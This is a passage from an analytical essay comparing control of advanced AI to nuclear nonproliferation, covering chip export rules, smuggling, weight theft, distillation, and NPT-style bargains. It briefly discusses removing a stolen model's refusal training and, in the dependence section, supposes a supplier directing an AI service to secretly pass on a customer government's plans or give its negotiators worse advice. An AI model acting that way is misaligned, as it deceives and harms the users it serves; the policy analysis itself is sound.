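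Enriching uranium is slow. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a basic centrifuge does about one unit a year. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium (90 per cent U-235) to contain 25 kilograms of U-235 takes about 5,400 units, so a plant with 5,400 basic centrifuges would need a year. A state that starts from reactor fuel with 4 per cent U-235 can go much faster, because roughly three-quarters of the work went into making that fuel.

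The IAEA keeps accounts of reactor fuel as well as weapons-grade material. Its basic measure is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---:|---:|
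| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% U-235) | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The quantities allow for waste in manufacturing and are not the minimum for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford.

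Inspectors try to visit each plant often enough to notice that a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing before the state could make a weapon from it. The IAEA's list of ways to fool them includes replacing real fuel rods with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, and taking a little at a time. A cheating state needs such tricks because taking uranium from a store leaves less there for inspectors to find. Inspections cannot stop a determined government (North Korea belonged to the NPT before it left and tested a bomb), but they make the attempt slower and easier to see.

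### Chips as the nearest counterpart

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to bomb material, and few companies can supply them, as Kahn and Horowitz describe in AI Frontiers. Nvidia dominates chip design. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. This supply chain is in some ways more concentrated than the nuclear one, since many countries mine uranium.

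A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip that has trained one model can start on another the next day. In that respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, and the equivalent of enriched uranium is the finished model weights, which anyone who has them can copy. Unlike centrifuges, chips can also serve a customer on another continent. A company can rent a foreign data centre, train a model there and download the weights, whereas enriched uranium has to be physically shipped.

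Kahn and Horowitz think even the chip bottleneck is temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop replacements. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, which is a problem nuclear inspectors have never had.

### A threshold that keeps falling

The IAEA's figures for enriched uranium are the same today as in its first safeguards glossary, from 1980. A regulator who wants an equivalent for AI might choose an amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, and track anyone able to train a model with that much computation. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, after five years.

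Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes 1,000 chips like those in the earlier treaty example.

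| Rate of algorithmic progress | Operations needed after five years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10^26 | 8 years |
| Halving every 14 months | 5 × 10^24 | 148 days |
| Halving every 8 months | 5.5 × 10^23 | 16 days |
| Threefold a year | 4 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| Halving every 5 months | 2.4 × 10^22 | 17 hours |

A thousand chips could therefore be harmless or alarming in five years, depending on which end of the range is right. The estimate also covers a period before AI systems did much AI research, so progress may now be faster. Faster chips would shorten the times further.

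A regulator could lower the compute threshold every year as algorithms improve. But a lower threshold would cover more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists, most of whom would have no interest in weapons, just as a smaller significant quantity would mean more nuclear inspections. The compute needed for a given capability may fall more slowly for outsiders than for the leading companies, since a company can keep a better algorithm secret for a while, though nuclear history suggests that such secrets may not last long.

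How much the falling threshold for training a capable model matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival's armed forces, a falling threshold is tolerable because the leaders' models also improve. A country that can train today's best model in five years may still be five years behind. If the aim is to keep everyone from reaching some fixed and dangerous ability, such as designing a pandemic virus, the controls fail once another country reaches it, even if the leaders have better models by then. An obsolete model with that ability would still be dangerous, just as a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still destroy a city.

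### American export rules and the ways around them

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has changed several times. It still bans sales of its most advanced chips there (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered applications to sell China some weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

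Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few of the licensed chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts access to rented chips. Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Data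 centres that already provide more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the US government thinks chips sold there are more likely to end up elsewhere.

The limit shows how algorithmic progress can weaken a rule without anyone breaking it. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the limit of 12 million units corresponds to 750 such chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. But if the same capability took only 4 × 10^23 operations five years from now, the same chips could finish in 16 days, and the data centre would still need no licence.

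Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

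The amount matters because diverting even a small share of a very large trade can supply enough chips for a large training run. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, so that $12 billion buys 300,000 chips. If a smuggler diverted one in 20, those 15,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in just over six months. Nuclear safeguards have a similar weakness, since a significant quantity of material can go missing from a large plant within the margin of measurement error. But the IAEA has accountants inside the plant, while no international agency counts chips after they are sold.

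### Theft, open release and distillation

Controls on chips don't stop anyone from copying models that already exist. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in a little over two hours. If the company limited data leaving its network to ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, which would give its security staff time to notice.

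If a thief copied an AI model's weights, the original would stay where it was, so a safeguards inspector who checked afterwards would find nothing missing. The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material works because that material can be in only one place at a time. Arresting the thief would not get the copy back either, since the thief might have sent it to a hundred people.

Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. If each copy takes eight chips, a group with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a company with a million can run 125,000. A government that wants AI to run its economy or direct an army needs copies on the larger scale, so chip controls can still hold it back. Those controls might not stop a group that wants help with one mass-casualty weapon, because ten copies might be enough.

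Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy them without stealing them. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Kahn and Horowitz suggest that such models may be good enough for most business uses, most crimes and many core military tasks, including intelligence and logistics. A government that agreed would have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a cartel of chip suppliers would have less influence over it.

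The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025, as President Biden was leaving office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* restricted the export of weights for certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed model weights from the export control list. American policy now focuses on the hardware used to make models and has no comparable control on their weights.

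Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends a strong model thousands of questions, keeps the best answers and trains a weaker model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this. They chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is economic because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

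In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies made millions of requests and extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly disguised their requests by sending them through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

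The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is hard to establish from the volume of text alone. They are also careless about dates. Their advisory connects DeepSeek's data collection with its V3 and R1 models, but it lists GPT-5 among the American models from which DeepSeek supposedly collected the data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out, so GPT-5's answers could only have gone into later versions.

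Chinese officials had already discussed the matter with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and gave as much weight to the developers' engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Better protection of American models would slow China considerably if the Americans are right, but not if the Chinese developers' own work explains most of the progress.

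Distillation is better suited to catching up with leading developers than to overtaking them. It cannot transfer everything a leading model can do, and training the student model still takes compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The nearest nuclear parallel is spent fuel. A country that buys a reactor for electricity also gets plutonium, because normal operation produces it in the fuel. Suppliers have dealt with this by inspecting the fuel or taking it back. An AI company's customers can likewise use the answers they buy to make a rival product, but the company cannot take the answers back.

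### Whose instructions a copy follows

A stolen copy of an aligned model can become unsafe because whoever runs it becomes its principal. If the original simply followed its operator's instructions, the copy will follow the thief's. If the developer trained it to refuse certain requests, the thief can cheaply undo that training.

The assumption that alignment holds under attack covers outsiders who try to mislead a system, but not a person who has the weights and can change the system itself. Developers might try to design weights that become useless if altered, but then they could not correct their own mistakes either, unless they alone kept a way to do so.

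Making a model's weights impossible to alter would not prevent distillation, which trains a different model on the original's outputs. The new model's developer chooses which outputs to use and can leave out every refusal. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Any limits the American companies had put on their own models gave them no control over what the new ones were for.

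Stolen warheads present a similar problem, but with a longer delay. A thief who could not get past a warhead's lock might take it apart for its plutonium and build another weapon. The IAEA estimates that this kind of work would take seven to ten days for a state that already has a complete and tested weapons factory. Retraining a model requires some chips, and a great many engineers have the skills to do it.

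Solving alignment would make theft more rewarding, because a stolen system that reliably adopts its new owner's aims is much more useful than one that might deceive its owner. Relying on a system that might be deceptive is especially risky for a general or a terrorist. The methods for aligning AI would probably also spread, so people who retrained a copy could be confident that it would serve them.

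### Wider access to weapons of mass destruction

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction are a larger threat from AGI to physical security than a disarming strike by a great power. If anyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about governments, because they fear retaliation, can agree on limits and have to consider how to keep their own people from getting sick.

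Nuclear deterrence offers little help against such people. A small group may have no territory to threaten, its members may be willing to die, and nobody may know who they were. This hardly mattered for nuclear weapons, because a group without a state's resources could not produce the fissile material.

Kahn and Horowitz are less alarmed. They say it is still uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people this kind of help, and that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to get. Having more physics graduates also makes them easier to get, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons. The comparison is a fair warning against treating all knowledge as contraband, but it does not hold for aligned AI. A physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help a murderer, or report him. Someone who has the weights of an aligned model can have a hundred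 copies working nonstop the same day, and none of them will refuse his requests or report him.

Fearon acknowledges that learning how to make a chemical or biological agent is only the first step. He also says that producing and spreading it on a large scale is difficult and easier to detect. An agent that spreads by itself would avoid much of that work, but he cites a review by biosecurity researcher Nicole Wheeler in which experts remain divided over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. Where such physical steps remain, controls on them would probably work better than controls on the model. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders.

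Controls on access could help a great deal even if some people got around them. Suppose one person in 100 million would attempt an attack, or 80 people worldwide, and that AI gives each of them a 1 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance of at least one successful attack that year is then 55 per cent. If controls keep the AI from 72 of the 80, it falls to 8 per cent. A nonproliferation regime that fails one time in ten would therefore remove most of the danger, though that failure rate would seem poor by nuclear standards. But one public release of the model's weights would give all 80 access at once, and no government could reverse it.

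Rival governments have good reasons to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI that can engineer chemical and biological weapons. Fearon recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and thinks the leading AI powers might do the same for this kind of AI. He expects it to be harder because wide access to AI for biology would probably bring enormous benefits, and monitoring laboratories for forbidden work would be very difficult. A government that kept the best biological AI from its hospitals would deny its citizens treatments, whereas the Soviet Union gave up little by keeping plutonium from its allies.

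### Whether defence gains as much as attack

A country can use its nuclear weapons to threaten retaliation, but not to stop another country's bomb from exploding. AI could protect people, which is the main reason to think that its spread would be less dangerous than the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon hopes that AGI would be as good at designing vaccines and antidotes as at designing pathogens. He also expects that if AI became much better at breaking into computers, it would improve just as much at finding and fixing their vulnerabilities. He does not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more if both had the same AI.

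How well defence works probably varies by field, because a defence has to reach everybody it protects. Software favours the defender because a company can find a flaw once and send the fix to a billion devices, though many old machines never receive one. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade billions of others to take it.

Defences need to be ready before attackers get the AI. Suppose the leading companies' models reach some dangerous ability six months before an open-weight model does, and the companies use those months to help defenders. If fixing the important software flaws takes four months, defenders finish two months before attackers get the AI. If preparing a vaccine takes 12 months, attackers have the AI for six months before the public has any protection. Extending the companies' lead to nine months would make no difference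 to the software but would halve the six months without a vaccine.

Solving alignment should shorten the time defenders need. A hospital could let a reliable system repair its computers without having an engineer approve every change, and a regulator could more readily trust an AI's analysis of a drug trial. Alignment would do less to speed up building a factory or waiting to see whether trial volunteers fall ill.

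The spread of AI to several major powers would also have one clear benefit, since it might prevent any of them from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Chip controls are therefore an awkward tool, because they mainly slow large states and do much less to stop a small group that needs ten copies of a model. Large states need many chips, and if they fall far behind, they may become frightened enough to consider sabotage.

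### How much time controls can buy

Kahn and Horowitz think export controls can give a country a temporary advantage but cannot permanently keep the technology from others. To estimate roughly how long that advantage might last, suppose controls leave a rival with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the rival's supply of chips stays constant, it makes up the difference in about 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is roughly 10. If its own industry also doubles its supply of chips every year, the gap shrinks by a factor of six each year, and the delay falls to about 1.3 years.

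Leaks shorten the delay further. If smuggled and rented chips leave the rival with a third of the computing power it would have had, instead of a tenth, the two delays fall to one year and about seven months. These figures are for models the rival trains from scratch. Distillation could shorten the delays, and theft could eliminate the delay for any stolen model.

Controls on enrichment technology could delay the spread of nuclear weapons for decades because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall rapidly. AI controls need constant tightening to preserve the same delay, since the resources needed to reach a given capability keep shrinking. Each round of tightening puts more pressure on other countries to find substitutes.

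A company that keeps its model's weights closed and runs the model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and correct a dangerous fault for every user at once. The three American agencies recommend that companies look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and share what they find with one another. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers to make the stolen data less valuable. Honest customers who looked suspicious could then get worse answers without knowing why.

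A delay of a year or two is valuable if governments use it for defensive work that takes a long time, such as building vaccine factories, setting up systems that detect new diseases, and replacing old software in hospitals and power stations. Kahn and Horowitz point out that a country could also use the time to extend its lead or win a larger share of the market. Those uses may benefit the country that imposes the controls, but they would leave the public no better protected when the technology spread.

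## International ownership and the sharing of benefits

Export controls slow other countries down without their consent, which gives those countries a strong reason to evade them. Nuclear diplomats twice looked for terms that other states might accept willingly, and both of their ideas now have AI versions. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. That plan failed, and in 1968 governments agreed instead on the NPT, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

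### The plan for an international owner

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their report of March 1946 was largely the work of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all uranium and other bomb material and to run every plant with a military application. States could still do peaceful research and operate power stations, using fuel from the Authority.

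International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to judge what the owner intends to do with the uranium. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, any national plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would have gained a great advantage. The United States would have handed over its bombs and factories in stages.

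President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch changed it in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He left mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment. The earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode.

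The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would have punished violators under its own laws, and the veto would have stayed. The United States would not disarm first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

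Soviet officials objected above all to the order of the steps. Baruch's plan opened with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States could go on making bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors could also have found targets for a preventive attack. And because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, one Soviet physicist predicted that any international authority would in reality be American.

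Historians and analysts disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND report that Hatz summarises, attribute the failure to Soviet fears that the plan would cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several fatal problems. Stalin was committed to his own bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. Any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

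The timing supports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that a fairer plan would not have been enough in 1946, since Stalin ordered his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented his plan. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as two superpowers of equal strength. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If they are right, a fairer plan for AI would not be enough either.

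### An international owner of AI

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governments should reconsider the 1946 idea for AI. Under their "International Monopoly", one organisation would control the most advanced systems. They expect this to need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that let each country develop AI under inspection, though it might erode national sovereignty.

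The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over a small industry. In 1946 there were nuclear plants in only a few places, and nobody knew their commercial value. AI is already a major part of the economy, so an international owner would have to leave most of it alone and take over only the training of frontier models. Companies and their shareholders would still lose a very valuable business.

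Spreading the facilities among countries would also work differently for AI. A government that seized a uranium enrichment plant would get that plant and the material inside it. Seizing a data centre might give a government the weights of the best model in the world, though it would have only its own share of the chips to run them on. The government could also copy the weights secretly while the organisation was still working normally, whereas nobody can secretly take over an enrichment plant full of international staff.

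The dispute over the veto would matter much more for jointly owned AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered Baruch's opposition to the veto pointless, because if a country broke the agreement, the others could go to war against it however the Security Council voted. Their reasoning holds only if the members can still fight. An organisation that owned the most advanced aligned AI might become stronger than any of its members, and its systems would do whatever its governing board intended. The board's voting rules would determine who held that power. Solving alignment would therefore give each government more reason to fear being outvoted, even though it would make a jointly owned system safer to operate.

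### Why most states accepted the NPT

By the mid-1960s several more countries seemed likely to build the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, and how serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. In the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology and promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

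Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. Neither was using the treaty to get ahead of the other. Such a balance may be harder to reach with AI because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. Even a state with excellent AI may therefore want to keep its rivals from getting it.

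The other states could tolerate the treaty because their neighbours renounced the bomb too, many had a nuclear-armed protector, and all could still have reactors. Oppenheimer's consultants had believed the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon. That turned out to be impossible, so suppliers have relied on safeguards instead. A country that accepts them still gets all the electricity a reactor can produce.

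The disarmament half of the bargain has gone badly. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the final deadlock largely to one sentence, which declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president never put the draft to a decision.

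The five nuclear powers in the treaty were an obstacle as well as Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that these powers, though divided on much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The removed passages included support for a successor to New START and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Negotiators also removed stronger language on legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that if they did not keep their side of the bargain, they should not assume other states would continue to forgo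 nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and Iran's dispute with the United States is weak evidence of whether Brazil or Japan still finds it worthwhile. But a state considering a similar bargain over AI would notice that the states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them immediately, and that 56 years later they still cannot make the nuclear powers disarm.

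### Three proposals for a bargain over AI

The IAEA is the most popular model for an international AI body. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for such a body when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer, according to AI Frontiers. Hatz finds that supporters want it to set standards, do technical research, carry out inspections and help countries use AI safely. Critics reply that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and that AI changes faster than an international agency can.

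An inspectorate also needs a way to get states to let its inspectors in. Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell reactors and fuel to a country that hasn't accepted safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving an AI agency similar leverage through a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would check a government's rules and regulators, which is less intrusive than inspecting each data centre.

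If alignment were solved, such a certificate could still show that a government prevents criminals from using AI to make biological weapons. But its neighbours would worry about what the government meant to do with its own systems, and the certificate would not show that.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems away from non-members. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, modelled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to spread civilian nuclear technology. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the restrictions on non-members are meant to stop anyone from undercutting it. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion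 and the loss of its supply of chips.

Most of the leverage in O'Keefe's proposed arrangement comes from the chip supply chain. He estimates that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value. If China builds its own chip industry, he thinks this would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China joined. He also acknowledges that the arrangement works best when private companies develop AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that built its own frontier systems for its armed forces would be regulating itself, and alignment would not make it any stricter.

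Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version NPT+. It would combine nonproliferation with norms on how states that have advanced AI may use it, and Hatz notes that it also includes benefit-sharing. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour this approach as a foundation because it is the only multilateral one with a strong precedent for powerful military technology. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology when they had no substitute for it. But they think it is too soon to say whether NPT+, inspections or an International Monopoly would suit AI best.

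The norms are an important addition because countries that gave up advanced AI would want some protection from those that kept it. But they would be harder to enforce than the nuclear norm, since a government could use AI to manipulate another country's politics without anyone being sure it had done so. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that their proposal could divide the world between a club of advanced states and everyone else, a complaint many countries already make about the NPT.

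### When the benefit is also the danger

All three proposals offer something in return for restraint, and this is where AI differs most from nuclear technology. A supplier can sell a country a power station without selling it a bomb. But the AI system that would help a country most, by running its industry and doing its research, could also plan its wars. O'Keefe recognises part of this problem, warning that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state leave the agreement and take the shared chips or model weights with it.

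How serious that would be depends on what the supplier shares.

| Benefit | What a state keeps if it breaks the agreement | What it loses if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money already paid | Future payments |
| Use of a model over the internet | Answers already received | The model, at once |
| AI chips on its own soil | The chips, until they wear out | Replacements |
| Model weights | The whole model | Later versions |

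Access over the internet seems to offer a way to separate the benefits of advanced AI from the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the case for this arrangement, in which users send requests to a model on somebody else's computers and never hold its weights. The supplier could then let a foreign hospital design a drug but refuse to help anyone design a pathogen. If alignment were solved, customers could not get past the model's refusals by rewording their requests, and without the weights they could not train the refusals away. Nuclear suppliers have never had a comparable way to stop a reactor from being used to make plutonium.

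This works well for narrow and terrible uses, such as biological weapons, because few honest customers need help with anything similar. It works much less well for ordinary military power, because armies and civilian economies both benefit from cheaper engines, faster shipping and better analysis of satellite pictures. Refusing all such work would make the service of little use to industry, but allowing it would strengthen the customer's armed forces. The supplier could make distillation harder by limiting how many answers the service gives, but that would also limit the benefit to customers.

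Countries that bought AI services from abroad would depend on their supplier more than countries that buy reactor fuel do. A reactor usually runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and several countries sell fuel, so a government that loses its supplier has time to find another. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices ran on a foreign AI service, they could all stop working within hours of losing access. The supplier would also receive a detailed record of what the government's officials were working on.

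Solving alignment could make this dependence more frightening. The customer gives the service its daily instructions, but the supplier decides which instructions take priority. A foreign supplier cannot use a reactor to spy on the customer's government, but it could tell an aligned AI system to pass on a ministry's plans or give its negotiators slightly worse advice, and the system would do so reliably and discreetly.

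The customer could partly protect itself by buying from rival suppliers. Several governments could also host a model together and require everyone's consent to change its instructions, provided they could check that nobody had altered it. Open-weight models offer some protection too. If a country can fall back on a free model that is some months behind the best one, it loses only the difference in capability when a supplier cuts it off. But access to the free model also gives the country less reason to accept restrictions.

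### What states without AI would lose

Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons and still became two of the richest countries in the world. A state that gave up advanced AI might not be able to do the same. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year with the best AI while the other grows by 3 per cent without it, the first will be nearly twice as large after ten years and 3.7 times as large after 20. It could then spend more on everything, including its armed forces.

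Poorer countries might suffer most. O'Keefe expects AI to favour the countries that develop it first and to make catch-up growth harder. Many countries have grown richer by making goods more cheaply than countries with higher wages. If AI and robots did the same work for less than even a poor worker's wage, poorer countries could no longer grow this way. Most of their people own too little property to live on without working.

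States without AI might also lose the means to enforce the bargain. A member of the NPT can withdraw on three months' notice, and an industrial country such as Japan could probably build a bomb fairly quickly after withdrawing. The nuclear powers therefore have some reason to keep such countries satisfied. A country that had spent ten years without advanced AI could threaten to leave an AI agreement, but it might lack the chips and engineers to catch up. In that case, its supplier could reduce the promised benefits year by year, and the country would have little choice but to accept the reductions.

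On the other hand, countries that lead in AI would have far more to offer than nuclear suppliers did. Building a reactor abroad takes years and costs billions, but a company that has already trained a model can serve another country for the price of the chips and electricity. If access raised growth in the second economy from 3 to 8 per cent, the first economy would be 20 per cent larger than the second after ten years, instead of 93 per cent larger. Such an offer might well tempt a government that had no realistic chance of building frontier AI. It would be much less attractive to a country such as China, which does have a realistic chance and would be giving it up for a service that a rival could withdraw.

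### Diplomacy in late 2026

Countries outside the leading group are already asking for a share. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Shared chips under regional control would ease the fear of a sudden cut-off more than a foreign service would. But a pool large enough to train dangerous models would raise the problem O'Keefe describes, that members could leave with what they were given.

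At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He suggested they start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account.

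Much of this agenda addresses malfunctioning AI and would be less necessary if alignment were solved. But Guterres also called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and testing models would not reverse that transfer. The summit's final statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. It is more an appeal for aid than a bargain like the NPT, because nobody has to pay and the recipients have not agreed to give up anything in return. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

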